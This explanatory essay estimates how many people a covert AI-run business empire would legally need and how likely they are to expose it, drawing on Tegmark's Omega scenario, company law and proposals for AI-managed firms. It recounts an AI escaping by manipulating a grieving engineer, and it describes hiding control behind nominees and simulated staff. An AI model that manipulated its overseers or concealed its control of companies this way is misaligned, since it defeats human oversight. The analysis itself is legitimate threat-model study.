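# How many people a covert AI business empire would need, and how likely one of them is to expose it

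## The scenario and the people in it

A covert AI enterprise is a group of companies run largely by artificial intelligence, under a common controller who keeps both the AI and the control secret. The idea comes up in discussions of how a small group with a hidden lead in AI might turn that lead into wealth, and the wealth into power, before competitors or governments could react. Software can do much of the work, but people still have to hold office in the companies, satisfy the bank and put up the buildings, and any of them may find something out and pass it on. Whether the scenario is plausible therefore depends partly on how many people the enterprise needs and partly on how people behave when they have a secret to keep.

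### The Omega Team

The best-known version is a piece of fiction by the physicist Max Tegmark. It is the prelude to *Life 3.0* (2017), his otherwise factual book on the future of AI, and it also ran in the magazine Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). Tegmark thinks such a fast and dramatic scenario is worth studying because nobody has shown it to be extremely unlikely, but he does not offer it as a forecast.

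The Omegas are a research team inside a larger AI company. They have nearly achieved general AI with a system named Prometheus, whose strongest skill is programming other AI systems. Their colleagues think they are dreamers who are decades from that goal. The chief executive chose the members for their talent, idealism and ambition, and has warned them that governments would go as far as kidnapping to stop the project or steal its code. They switch the system on at nine one Friday morning, while their families think they are on a corporate retreat.

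By nightfall Prometheus has redesigned itself several times, and the Omegas set it to earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs such as transcribing audio. They have spent the previous months opening thousands of accounts there under invented names. Prometheus can handle about half the categories of work. Every dollar spent on rented computing brings back more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. Their income stops growing at roughly $1 million a day, because anything more would draw attention. That is still enough that they don't need to ask their own company's chief financial officer for cash, which might have prompted questions.

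Secrecy continues to affect what they sell. They decide against hacking for inside information to bet on share prices, because the profit would not be worth the attention it might attract. They also reject computer games, mainly because they fear Prometheus would use the code to escape onto the internet, but partly because a curious customer might take a game apart. They settle on a media company that streams animated series, which has the advantage that nobody asks who the actors are.

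The media company has no public link to the Omegas. It claims to buy most of its programmes from independent producers, typically start-ups in poorer countries, but the Omegas have invented these suppliers and placed them where few journalists would visit. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and $100 million a day within three. The Omegas then pay for data centres, again through companies with no visible links to one another, and for laboratories that build better computer hardware from Prometheus' designs. New firms in South Korea, Finland, Germany, the United States and elsewhere bring out batteries, solar panels and drugs. Within a year of the launch the group also runs news channels, some of which cater to opposing political camps under apparently different owners. By the end of the scenario, the group has displaced national governments.

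All this takes a good many employees, and Tegmark is specific about what some of them believe and vague about others.

| People the Omegas hire | What they are told or believe |
|---|---|
| Marketing and office staff at the invented film suppliers | They tell callers that the production team works elsewhere and gives no interviews. Whether they believe it, Tegmark does not say. |
| Spokespeople in a Manhattan office | They elaborate on the cover story. Tegmark again does not say how much they know. |
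| Screenwriters in many countries | They think they are developing new series in the ordinary way. None has heard of Prometheus. |
| Builders and operators of the data centres | They think they work for a commercial cloud provider whose sales staff sit somewhere else. |
| Scientists and engineers at several sites | They think the research reports they receive come from colleagues at the other sites. |
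| A "crack team of lawyers" | They keep the chain of control out of view. Tegmark does not say what they know. |

The gaps in the right-hand column matter. Tegmark explains that a screenwriter or a data-centre technician would suspect nothing because the network of subcontractors is so confusing that each person assumes somebody else is doing most of the work. The story gives no such explanation for the lawyers, who succeed in hiding the ownership chain even though they would have to see at least part of it to do so.

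### What has to hold for the secret to last

The plot depends on several assumptions. The Omegas are "all in, 100 percent", and in the prelude none of them changes their mind, quarrels over money or has a spouse who talks. Employees accept that the interesting part of the business always happens at another site, and reporters do not travel to check. No banker, auditor or tax inspector appears. Outsiders begin to speculate early on that the media company has powerful AI, but a publicity campaign is enough to deal with them. The arrangement also has to last for years. The hardware programme and the first phase of the news strategy each take about two years, and the takeover as a whole takes longer.

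Tegmark returns to the story in the book's fourth chapter and points out some of its weaknesses. Hiding so large a project from state surveillance would be hard even with today's technology, and advances in AI may make it harder. In one variant, armed agents raid the headquarters and seize the system. In another, Prometheus targets Steve, a junior team member whose wife has recently died. It shows him a convincing simulation of her during a night shift, and within two nights he has broken the team's security rules. The episode is about the AI escaping and only indirectly about leaks, but it bears on the assumption of total loyalty, since the chief executive chose every member by hand and one of them still gave way after a bereavement. Tegmark adds that requiring two people at the terminal would not solve the problem, since a sufficiently persuasive system might win over a whole group.

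After escaping, Prometheus builds a business empire of its own. It still hires people, especially as spokespeople for its companies, but most of them believe they work for a large human organisation. Nearly everyone they meet by video, from the job interview to the board meeting, is a simulation. Prometheus also needs far fewer lawyers, because it drafts almost all the legal documents itself. In this version, hardly anyone in the business has to know that an AI runs it.

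Across the two versions, the number of people who know the secret could range from almost nobody to the whole Omega Team, its lawyers and an unknown share of its spokespeople. Tegmark never gives a figure, not even for the Omegas. The plot also doesn't address how many people such a plan would need or how long all of them would stay silent. How long they would stay silent depends on the leak rate, the chance per year that a given person who knows the secret discloses it.

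### Four roles

Counting requires categories, and four will do.

The *core group* is the people who hold the AI and direct the whole enterprise. In the story, these are the Omegas and their chief executive.

*Directors and signatories* are the people who are named on a company's papers and sign its contracts, accounts and official filings. Tegmark mentions "intermediaries" and "proxies" but never introduces one, although a group with firms in half a dozen countries would have needed many.

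*Gatekeepers* are the lawyers, bankers, accountants and company-formation agents whose services a company needs and who may have a legal duty to vet or report their clients. Lawyers are the only gatekeepers in the story.

*Staff* covers everyone else on the payroll or under contract, from screenwriters to the people who run the data centres.

A company's *beneficial owner* is the human being who ultimately owns or controls it, whoever is named on its papers. A *nominee director* is a director on paper who acts on someone else's instructions. The person giving the instructions is called the nominator, or "shadow director", in the international definitions in *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a note from the FSRC, the financial regulator of the Caribbean island of Nevis. A *front company* has real or apparent business and hides who controls it, while a shell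 company has no employees or operations of its own. Tegmark calls the Omegas' companies shells, but most of them are fronts, since they recruit staff and sell things.

Real cases suggest that hiding an owner usually takes other people. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, studied 106 cases of hidden ownership. Their report, *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), found nominees in a large majority of the cases, often informal ones such as a spouse, a child or a business associate. Owners rarely kept control through a complicated structure without some intermediary or stand-in. The authorities know about all of these schemes, so the cases cannot show how often concealment works, and none involved an AI that could do the paperwork. Still, the pattern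 counts against the idea of a business empire with no human beings between the core group and the companies.

The roles can also overlap. In the same cases, the professionals most likely to supply directors were the firms that form and administer companies for clients. One person may therefore be both gatekeeper and director, and a count should include that person only once.

### Who knows, and who might notice

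People in the same role can differ in what they know. A *witting collaborator* knows that the enterprise has a hidden controller or a secret AI behind it. An *unwitting participant* works for or serves the enterprise without knowing either. A lawyer who sets up the chain of companies between the Omegas and a Finnish solar-panel maker, and knows who controls it, would be witting. A technician who replaces servers in one of the data centres, and believes it is an ordinary cloud business, is unwitting.

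The lawyer can confess the secret itself, perhaps with documents, to a prosecutor, a reporter, a regulator or a friend. The technician has nothing to confess but can notice something odd, for instance that a supposedly commercial data centre never seems to get customer complaints. An engineer might wonder why nobody has ever met the brilliant colleagues at the other site. Such observations prove little, but they can start an inquiry, and far more people would be in a position to make them.

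FATF and Egmont Group judged about half of the professional intermediaries in their cases to be complicit and the rest unwitting or negligent. Among company-formation firms, the more common kind of complicity was wilful blindness, a middle condition in which the professional senses that something is wrong but avoids finding out what. Accountants were the hardest to use without their knowledge, probably because they can read the books. Lawyers were unwitting or negligent in a number of cases.

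Only four of the intermediaries recognised something suspicious and reported it as the international standards require, which is the finding most favourable to a covert enterprise. So unwitting gatekeepers often fail to notice anything suspicious, or at least do not report it. It would be rash to assume the same for the Omegas, whose companies overtake Netflix in two months and would attract much more curiosity than a dormant firm with a bank account.

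### Three kinds of exposure

"The secret" is really three separate facts, and a leak may give away one without the others.

An outsider may learn *that a company has a hidden owner*. That alone need not suggest a crime, because appointing nominees is lawful in most countries and people have legitimate reasons for doing it. But the rules are tightening. Open Ownership's *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data* explains that the revised international standard requires countries to take measures against the misuse of nominees, and that one option is to make nominees declare their status and name the person behind them. In countries that take this option, a nominee who obeys the law routinely discloses part of the hidden ownership arrangement.

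An outsider may instead learn *that several companies share one controller*. This does more damage, because it reveals that a number of unremarkable firms are really one very large one. Two news channels that serve rival parties lose their credibility when their audiences find out that the same people own both. Few individuals could reveal the link, since a nominee director may know only one company and one set of instructions. A lawyer or banker who serves several of the companies, or an investigator who compares their records, is more likely to see it. In Tegmark's story, struggling news networks sell to consortia that "later turned out to be controlled by the Omegas", but Tegmark doesn't say who found out or what happened as a result.

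The last possibility is that an outsider learns *that a secret AI runs the companies*. Only the core group can testify to this directly. A director who confesses everything may reveal that orders came from an unknown principal without knowing that a machine wrote them. But of all the secrets, this is the easiest for outsiders to guess without an insider's help, because the products are evidence of it. The speculation about the Omegas' media company begins this way, while its ownership is still hidden and everyone who knows about Prometheus is still keeping quiet.

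## Acts for which the law demands a human being

A covert AI enterprise would have to include some people because company law requires them. A company can own a factory, borrow money and sue, but only if someone acts for it, and for certain acts that someone must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. Jung (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations*, points out that no jurisdiction yet recognises "e-personhood", or legal personhood for software, so appointing a robot to a board is void even in countries that let one company serve as a director of another. Jung's example is Vital, a program that a Hong Kong venture capital firm presented as a board member around 2014, although it was legally only an observer.

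For some acts the law requires only a human's name and signature, but for others it requires someone who makes decisions. The second requirement is harder to reconcile with a secret controller, because a person who makes decisions has to know what is going on.

| Act | Rule | Human beings required | May a company do it instead? | Decide, or only be named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a company (UK, France, Germany, Delaware) | One founder is enough | None | Yes | Only named |
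| Sign the articles of a German GmbH | Notarial form | One, who may be a representative | No | Only named |
| Direct a UK private company | At least one director is a natural person | One | Only alongside the human director | Decide |
| Direct a Delaware corporation | Every director is a natural person | One | No | Decide |
| Manage a German GmbH | Every managing director is a natural person | One | No | Decide |
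| Manage and supervise a German AG | Management board, plus a supervisory board of at least three | Four | No | Decide or supervise |
| Manage a French SARL | One or more natural persons | One | No | Decide |
| Preside over a French SAS | One president | None | Yes | Decide |
| Direct a British Virgin Islands company | One director | None | Yes | Decide |
| Act as secretary of a UK private company | Optional since 2008 | None | Yes | Keep records |
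| Be the tax contact of a US company | One "responsible party" | One | No | Control the company's funds |
| Testify for a company in a US federal lawsuit | The company designates a witness | One | No | Give evidence |
| Direct a Delaware credit-card bank | At least five directors, each under oath | Five | No | Decide |

### Founder, notary and secretary

The founder of an ordinary company need not be human. In Delaware, the US state best known for incorporations, any "person, partnership, association or corporation" may file the founding certificate under the *General Corporation Law*, wherever it resides. In France, founders may be natural or legal persons, according to course notes from the Université de Montpellier, and a single founder can set up a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), a flexible form of company with shares, under *Article L227-1 of the French Commercial code*.

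When a corporation is the founder, a person still signs for it, but that person can have no further part in the business. The Delaware statute expressly provides for an incorporator who acts as another person's employee or agent, and the incorporator's powers can end with the filing. The certificate must also name a registered agent, who receives official papers locally. Meeting this first requirement therefore takes little more than a name, and the liability is correspondingly small.

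Germany requires more at this stage. The founders of a GmbH, the ordinary German limited company, must sign its articles before a notary, who identifies whoever appears, reads the document aloud and certifies the signatures. They have been able to do this by video since 2022. A representative with a certified power of attorney may stand in for a founder, so the law requires an identified human being, but not necessarily the one in charge. Founders and managing directors who give false information to get the company registered must compensate the company and may be prosecuted.

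The company secretary, once a compulsory second officer in Britain, mostly no longer adds to the number of people a company needs. Private companies have not had to appoint one since April 2008, according to Company Law Club's *Number of Directors*. Delaware still requires an officer to record the minutes, but one person may hold every office.

### The director

Before the *Companies Act 2006*, British law placed no restriction on companies serving as directors, so one company could be run entirely by others (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). Section 155 of the Act requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, and section 157 sets a minimum age of 16. According to the Act's official notes, a company can therefore no longer be the sole director of another, though it may serve alongside a human director. A public company needs at least two directors, only one of whom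 must be human.

A breach does not immediately end the company, but the government may direct it to appoint a human director within a period of one to three months. If they ignore the direction, the company and its officers, who for this purpose include any shadow director, commit an offence.

Parliament voted in 2015 to go further and ban corporate directors, with limited exceptions, but the ban is still not fully in force. The law firm Burness Paull tells clients in *Appointing and resigning company directors* that they may keep corporate directors for now. Companies House, the British company registry, describes the planned exceptions in *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, a transition plan it updated in August 2026. A corporate director's own board will have to consist entirely of human beings with verified identities, and overseas companies will not qualify.

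Delaware allows a board of one but requires every member to be a natural person. German law has the same requirement for both the GmbH and the AG, the stock corporation. Researchers at the University of Münster are testing the hypothesis that lawmakers deliberately reserved these offices for humans (*Corporate law between anthropocentrism and self-driving corporation*). The AG also needs a supervisory board of at least three people, none of whom may sit on the management board, so it needs at least four people in total. The minimum therefore depends on the form of company as well as the country.

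In France, whether a company's manager must be human depends on the company's legal form. *Article L223-18* of the commercial code requires a SARL, the traditional small limited company, to be managed by one or more natural persons. An SAS's legal representative is its president, according to *Comment identifier le représentant légal d'un organisme ?* (2018), a guide from the French transparency authority HATVP, and that president may be another company. The SAS is now the most common form for new French companies, according to teaching materials from UNJF, a network of French-speaking law faculties.

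The British Virgin Islands, a leading offshore centre, are similarly permissive. Their Business Companies Act requires only one director, which can be another company. A licensed registered agent in the territory must also act for the company, so people there are involved even when the board includes no human. In both places, the need for a human shifts to whoever directs the corporate director, and that person may live in a country with a stricter rule. Whether the chain could lawfully end without a human depends on how the law treats companies designed to run without a human manager.

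Nearly all these legal systems formally require directors to make decisions themselves. A British director must exercise independent judgment. According to Jung, the board of a German or Swiss stock corporation may use AI for information, scenarios and advice but cannot hand over strategy, the basic organisation of the company or the monitoring of its managers. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business, although the company's charter may assign those powers elsewhere.

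But registration does not test any of this. A registrar can see that Jane Smith has accepted office, but not whether she reads the papers she signs. She could approve everything by email, since Delaware lets a board act by unanimous written consent without meeting. Her judgment usually comes under legal scrutiny only after something has gone wrong.

### Showing that the director exists

Britain used to do little to check the names on its company register. In March 2024, Companies House gained the power to remove the names and addresses of people whose details had been put on the register without their consent. Identity verification became mandatory on 18 November 2025. A new company now cannot register until its directors have proved who they are, and an existing company cannot appoint a new director who has not done so. People who own or control a company must also verify their identity.

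Identity verification is simple for a person with ordinary papers. Companies House accepts a biometric passport from any country, or a British photo driving licence, through an online service, and authorised professionals can also carry out the check. The law firm Penningtons notes in *Companies House confirms mandatory identity verification from 18 November 2025* that the duty extends to individual directors of overseas companies with a UK establishment, even those who take no part in the British business.

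After a year, about 90% of live companies had complied and the registry had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The exercise also produced over 75,000 corrections to personal data. Companies House expects the remaining companies to be compliant or on a path to enforcement by the end of March 2027. People who file documents for companies will not have to verify their identity until November 2027 at the earliest.

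Under these rules, the simulated colleagues in Tegmark's story could still chair a video call, but they could not lawfully become British directors. The check does not establish that the real person with the passport is in charge. An unverified director commits an offence, but anything he or she does on the company's behalf remains valid.

Early penalties have been light. In September 2026 the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first convictions under the new rules. A London court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs and surcharges, for verification and late-filing offences. The largest fine went to a man who had verified his own identity but let his unverified co-director keep making decisions and signing accounts. A named director can therefore be punished for what another does, which gives him a reason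 to watch the other.

### The tax number, the return and the witness

In the United States, the most awkward requirement for a covert AI business comes after the company is formed. A new company needs an employer identification number before it can open a bank account or run a payroll, and the application must name a "responsible party". The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines this as someone who owns or effectively controls the entity and directly or indirectly manages its funds. The responsible party must be a human being unless the applicant is a government body, and the company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days.

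Under this rule, a nominee with little or no control over the assets cannot apply for an employer identification number (EIN), and the Internal Revenue Service tells companies that have listed one to correct the record. An individual with authority to bind the company must also sign the form, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*. *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, by the law firm Nossaman, says the policy is meant to prevent fraud and to avoid "zombie entities" with no live person for the tax office to contact.

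If a covert enterprise names its responsible party honestly, the controller's name could end up in a government file. This does not always happen, because a corporation's responsible party is usually its principal officer, and the ultimate owner may be several companies away. But the rule excludes nominees, such as a figurehead who knows nothing, so the officer must really manage the money and would therefore know a good deal about the business.

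An officer must also sign an American corporation's tax return under penalty of perjury. An officer who wilfully declares something they do not believe to be true commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison. The officer may rely on figures from an accountant or a machine, but must make the declaration personally.

Unlike formation and tax, a lawsuit is unpredictable, and it can put a human being under oath at a time someone else chooses. In American federal civil cases, an opponent may require a company to designate one or more people to testify on its behalf about matters within its knowledge. The witness does not have to be a director or to have made the decisions in question, but the company must prepare the witness with information reasonably available to it, which may mean explaining how those decisions came about. A witness who lies can be personally prosecuted for perjury.

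### What it can cost to lend a name

Under English law, a director who only signs documents owes the same duties as everyone else on the board. Every director, however inexperienced, must show at least the care expected of a reasonably diligent person carrying out the same functions, and a director with special expertise must meet a higher standard.

In *Lexi Holdings v Luqman* (2009), the Court of Appeal held two directors liable for tens of millions of pounds after their brother, the managing director, stole from the company. The sisters had not taken part in the thefts, but they had left him to run the business and had kept quiet about his earlier convictions for dishonesty.

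The use of AI adds grounds for a claim. Jung lists premature or unsuitable use, poor selection, poor monitoring and the delegation of tasks that a board must keep. In one of Jung's examples, a Swiss company's automated personnel system fails to pay health insurance contributions, so an employee cannot recover treatment costs. The employee may claim against the responsible board members but must prove the damage and the fault.

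Not knowing about a company's AI agents gives a director only limited protection. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that such agents already operate without approval inside most organisations and that directors are frequently unaware of them. They argue, mainly from Australian law with British and American parallels, that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves and so ought to know about harm from these agents. If they are right, a nominee director may breach their duty by never asking how a company with three employees produces ten thousand engineering drawings a week.

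Delaware law is more lenient toward uninformed directors. A director who relies in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts, is fully protected. A charter may also remove directors' liability to the company or its shareholders for damages, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. These rules therefore protect a director who honestly believes the cover story more than one who knows it is false.

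Under *Article L223-22 of the French Commercial code*, the managers of a SARL are liable to the company and to third parties for legal breaches and mismanagement. *Article L227-8 of the French Commercial code* applies the liability rules for public-company boards to the president and officers of an SAS.

Appointing a company as president does not always shield the people behind it from liability. French courts can make managers contribute to the unpaid debts of a failed company. When the manager is itself a company, this liability extends to its human permanent representative, according to CREDA (2025), the business-law research centre of the Paris chamber of commerce. CREDA also describes a dispute in which the Court of Cassation accepted a defence from the head of a Swiss company, which suggests that the liability does not automatically reach everyone who runs a company serving as president.

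### Why liability can turn a nominee into a defector

Being a nominee is a bad deal once trouble starts. The controller gives the orders and takes the profits, but creditors, prosecutors and tax inspectors have the nominee's name and address. The controller's identity is often the most useful information the nominee can give them.

The law gives nominees several reasons to implicate others. In Britain, a shadow director counts as an officer for many company offences and owes the general duties of a director so far as they can apply, so a nominee who names the controller has someone to share the blame. French courts divide damages between SARL managers who took part in the same acts, which gives each manager a reason to produce evidence about the others. A cautious nominee also has good reason to keep emails and payment records that prove where the instructions came from, which would protect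 the nominee in court and could expose the enterprise.

The controller must also decide how much to tell the nominee. A director who knows nothing cannot confess much, but may be alarmed by ordinary things such as a large tax bill or a letter from a regulator. Knowing the truth may make the director calmer and better able to answer a banker's questions, but he or she then loses the protections for good faith and becomes a witting collaborator. Replacing a nervous director leaves traces, because a British company must report the departure within 14 days and the former director still knows whatever he or she learned.

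Still, liability does not automatically make people talk. A nominee who knowingly signed false documents would have to confess to an offence to explain them. The controller can promise to pay for lawyers, and the first British fines would worry almost no one. The heaviest civil claims also tend to follow insolvency or theft. An enterprise as profitable as Tegmark's would pay its suppliers and taxes on time, so a director might serve for years without facing a creditor's claim. Liability becomes a strong motive to talk only when there is an accident, a tax investigation or a lawsuit, and a group with many companies would have more of those.

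### Banking, medicine and defence

Companies House has charged £100 to register an ordinary British company online since February 2026. With one verified director, the company can start trading in software, film or consulting. The requirements are much stricter for holding deposits, making drugs or handling military secrets, because the authorities examine the company's people as well as its paperwork.

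Banking has the clearest numbers. Under Delaware law, a credit-card bank must have at least five directors (Counsel Stack, *Delaware § 1531 (Directors)*, 2026), each of whom must swear to perform the duties faithfully (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 5. Banking § 1531. Directors*). European Union law requires at least two people to *effectively* direct a bank's business, and British regulators approve a bank's senior managers individually before they start. These rules require people who make decisions and have enough knowledge and experience to convince a supervisor, so a relative who only lends a name would have trouble getting through the interview.

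The EU's medicines directive requires a drug manufacturer to have at least one "qualified person" permanently at its disposal. This person must have a suitable degree and practical experience, and certifies every batch before it goes on sale. A company that holds the authorisation to market a drug also needs a qualified person to monitor side effects. EU manufacturing standards add separate heads of production and quality control, each independent of the other. One person may hold several of these posts, but a drug maker needs at least two people. Member states must be able to suspend a batch certifier who fails in the duty and to bring proceedings against them personally. The certifier may know nothing about who owns the company but will know where its production data came from.

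For American defence work, the government also investigates each key person. A contractor with access to classified information has to appoint a senior management official, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats, all with security clearances. One person may hold more than one of these posts. The company must also disclose foreign ownership, control or influence, and report any changes. These people have to vouch for facts that a covert enterprise would want to hide, and making false statements to the government is a crime.

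When the Omegas move from cartoons to drugs and batteries, they therefore go from businesses that legally require hardly anyone to some that require qualified people with their own careers and licences to lose. Tegmark's story includes the products but not these people. The effect on secrecy depends on how much each of them must know, but the enterprise can no longer choose them for discretion alone.

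### The legal minimum

A single simple company in Britain, Delaware or Germany needs at least one human being, not counting outsiders such as the notary. The same person can be founder, sole director and signatory, and in Delaware also the secretary and the contact for the tax office. A French SARL also needs one person. A French SAS or a British Virgin Islands company can have another company in its top office, but people must still sign on behalf of that other company.

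For one regulated company, taking the Delaware credit-card bank as the example, the minimum is five: five directors, each under oath.

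## Companies designed to run without a human manager

A French SAS may have another company as its president, and that company may itself be run by another, but the chain ordinarily ends with a human being. For more than a decade, a few American lawyers have argued that it doesn't have to. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina drafted laws that would let software run a company openly. Such a company would be useful to a covert AI enterprise only if it reduced the number of people who might talk and could be set up without telling the authorities who was behind it.

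### An LLC that follows a program

The argument comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, who set it out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed it in later articles. It concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a common form for small American businesses. An LLC has owners, whom the law calls members, but it needs no board of directors. Its internal rules come from an operating agreement, a contract that the members can write almost as they please. Bayern's method has three steps:

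1. A human founder forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder resigns and appoints no successor.

The company now has nobody in it. It can still own property, sign contracts and sue, because an LLC is a legal person, and its agreement still ties its actions to the program's output. For most business purposes, this control gives the software the equivalent of legal personhood, although the software itself never becomes a legal person.

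The last step is doubtful. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model law that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that a founder can override in the operating agreement, because the model law does not list it among the provisions that an operating agreement may not change. States word their LLC laws differently, so the answer may vary by state.

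In Bayern's later version, the founder forms two LLCs with the same kind of agreement, makes each the sole member of the other, and then leaves both. This avoids the difficulty because each company always has a member, even though no human owns or manages either one.

The method depends on the freedom of contract that legislatures gave LLCs, and it does not work for ordinary corporations. Even *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article in favour of AI managers, concedes that current law requires corporate managers to be natural persons.

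Other lawyers doubt that it works for LLCs either. Matthew Scherer, who writes on the regulation of AI, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes. He said that legislatures wrote them for businesses that people own, and that a court would not let a founder use gaps in the text to create an ownerless company that no legislature had debated. A judge might also disregard an arrangement in which two LLCs own only each other, since its only purpose is to get around a rule.

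In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern replied that such objections are predictions about how judges will feel and aren't based on a rule that prevents such companies. He thought American courts were more likely to apply LLC statutes as written than to resist doing so because the result is strange or because they fear robots.

No court appears to have ruled on either version, so the disagreement remains unresolved. The general idea still has prominent supporters, including John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they recall that one of them wrote in *Science* in 2023 that several states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI agent runs by itself.

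Even if Bayern is right, the company would still involve people. The founder signs the first filing or hires someone to sign it, and will still know exactly what the company is for after resigning. The company also needs a registered agent. A tax number is harder to get, because an LLC that no human controls has nobody it can truthfully name to the IRS as its "responsible party". Without the number, it could not have a bank account or a payroll, so it could not do most of what the Omegas did.

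The method also doesn't suit a group like the Omegas, who want to keep secret control of their companies, because Bayern's founder gives control away. A founder who kept steering the program from outside would still be a hidden owner. The design would be more useful to an AI that had escaped from its owners, as Prometheus does in Tegmark's alternative ending.

### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thought Bayern was right and found the conclusion alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime, terrorism and other antisocial business, because that is where having no controllers to send to prison gives them the greatest advantage over other firms.

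A program can trade and accumulate wealth under a company's name, so customers and suppliers need never learn that they are dealing with software. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this. American states do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can move their registration to avoid hostile rules, and states and countries compete for registration fees.

LoPucki believed that software could lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries. That is hard to reconcile with British and German rules that require a human director, unless the director only follows the program's instructions. The point about American registers still holds, because although Congress passed a law in 2021 that made companies report their owners to the Treasury, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States in March 2025.

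*Human Indignity* (2018), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, discusses LoPucki's list of reasons a person might set up such an entity, the first of which is terrorism. It also describes how a company could create a "suicidal corporation" that would carry out a single task, legal or not, and then cease to exist, so that nobody could hold the originator responsible. Yampolskiy also imagines using human figureheads, who could reveal the scheme.

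These 2018 forecasts concern a different kind of company. LoPucki's entity conceals that it is software, but it has no human controller to protect, whereas a covert AI enterprise is still run by its core group, whose members could go to prison.

### Companies governed by blockchain software

Several American states have already passed laws for companies governed by blockchain software, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A blockchain is a shared ledger that can also run programs called smart contracts, which move money when set conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, makes its decisions through such programs, usually after a vote by the people who hold its digital tokens. Wyoming created a form of LLC for DAOs in 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed its own DAO act in 2022.

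Wyoming's law assumes that there are members. The company must have "DAO" or a similar label in its name and a registered agent in the state, and its founding papers must give a public identifier for the smart contract that runs it. On an open blockchain, anyone can then follow the program's transactions. The people involved are the organisers, the agent and the token holders, some of whom may be known to outsiders only by a blockchain address. The form can therefore hide a person's identity, but it is of little use to a company posing as an ordinary film supplier because it exposes the business.

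Blycha and colleagues stress that when the law has treated a non-human entity as a person, responsibility could still be traced to identifiable humans. Courts have taken a similar approach to DAOs that never registered. In 2023 a federal court in California gave judgment against Ooki DAO, which it treated as an association of token holders. A year later another judge in the same district allowed a claim that Lido DAO was a general partnership to proceed, which could make some of its large investors liable for its debts. Neither case involved AI or tested Bayern's argument, since both organisations had token holders to pursue. But the cases suggest that a judge who is told that nobody runs a business will look for people to hold responsible.

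### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The most detailed plan for a company with an AI manager is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules for the firms it admits. The manager of an AIC would be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on set goals without routine human supervision.

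Each AIC has a single member, which provides the capital and receives the profits. During the trial, that member must be a company or similar body organised in Delaware, because the programme is not open to individuals. If the AIC loses its AI agent, the member has 30 days to designate another and must run the business in the meantime. The member therefore needs people who understand the business well enough to take over without notice.

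The draft includes humans in other roles. An applicant names an individual as its point of contact with the state. The member also designates an individual, the "member representative", to act for it, and the draft doesn't prohibit one person from doing both jobs. The AIC's registered agent must already serve more than 50 ordinary companies and must have an officer, director or managing agent who is generally present in a real office during business hours. If the member is a Delaware corporation, all of its directors are also human.

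A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, decides whom to admit. An applicant must describe what the AI will do, the risks to other people and the plan for winding down the test. It must also disclose any criminal convictions and regulatory proceedings involving its key personnel, and swear that it is technically able to terminate the AI agent. The committee normally decides within 30 days, and a rejected applicant cannot appeal.

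The AIC must hold at least the minimum capital set by the Secretary of State in cash or near-cash assets, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum. The member must top up this capital when it falls short, and creditors can enforce that duty. In return, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it owns the company. It loses that protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it allows business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose.

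The rules on records are unusually strict. The AI agent and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. The member must keep the business records for at least two years after the test and show them to the state on request. The draft also presumes that an AIC knows every fact its AI agent holds or can derive, so no one can plead that the company was unaware of information its agent had. It presumes, too, that the agent intended whatever it did.

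A test may last up to 24 months, and the whole programme up to 30. The official who administers the programme may suspend a participant at once and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken the law, strayed from the approved plan or acted against the interests of the state or its residents. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC for cause. The drafters also ruled out Bayern's designs, because an AIC without a member dissolves, whatever its operating agreement says, and one AIC may not be the member of another.

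The table sets out who would learn what under the draft.

| Who | What they would learn |
|---|---|
| Anyone who consults the public filing | The company's name, which must include "AIC", "A.I.C." or the full phrase; the name of its member; its registered agent; its purpose; the fact that an AI agent runs it |
| Each organisation that deals with it | The member's name and contact details; the registration number; the expected end date; where to complain |
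| The registered agent | How to reach the member representative |
| The committee and the administrator | The point of contact; the legal history of key personnel; the test plan; proof of capital; any business record they ask for |
| Other state, federal and foreign authorities | Whatever the committee or the administrator passes on to them |

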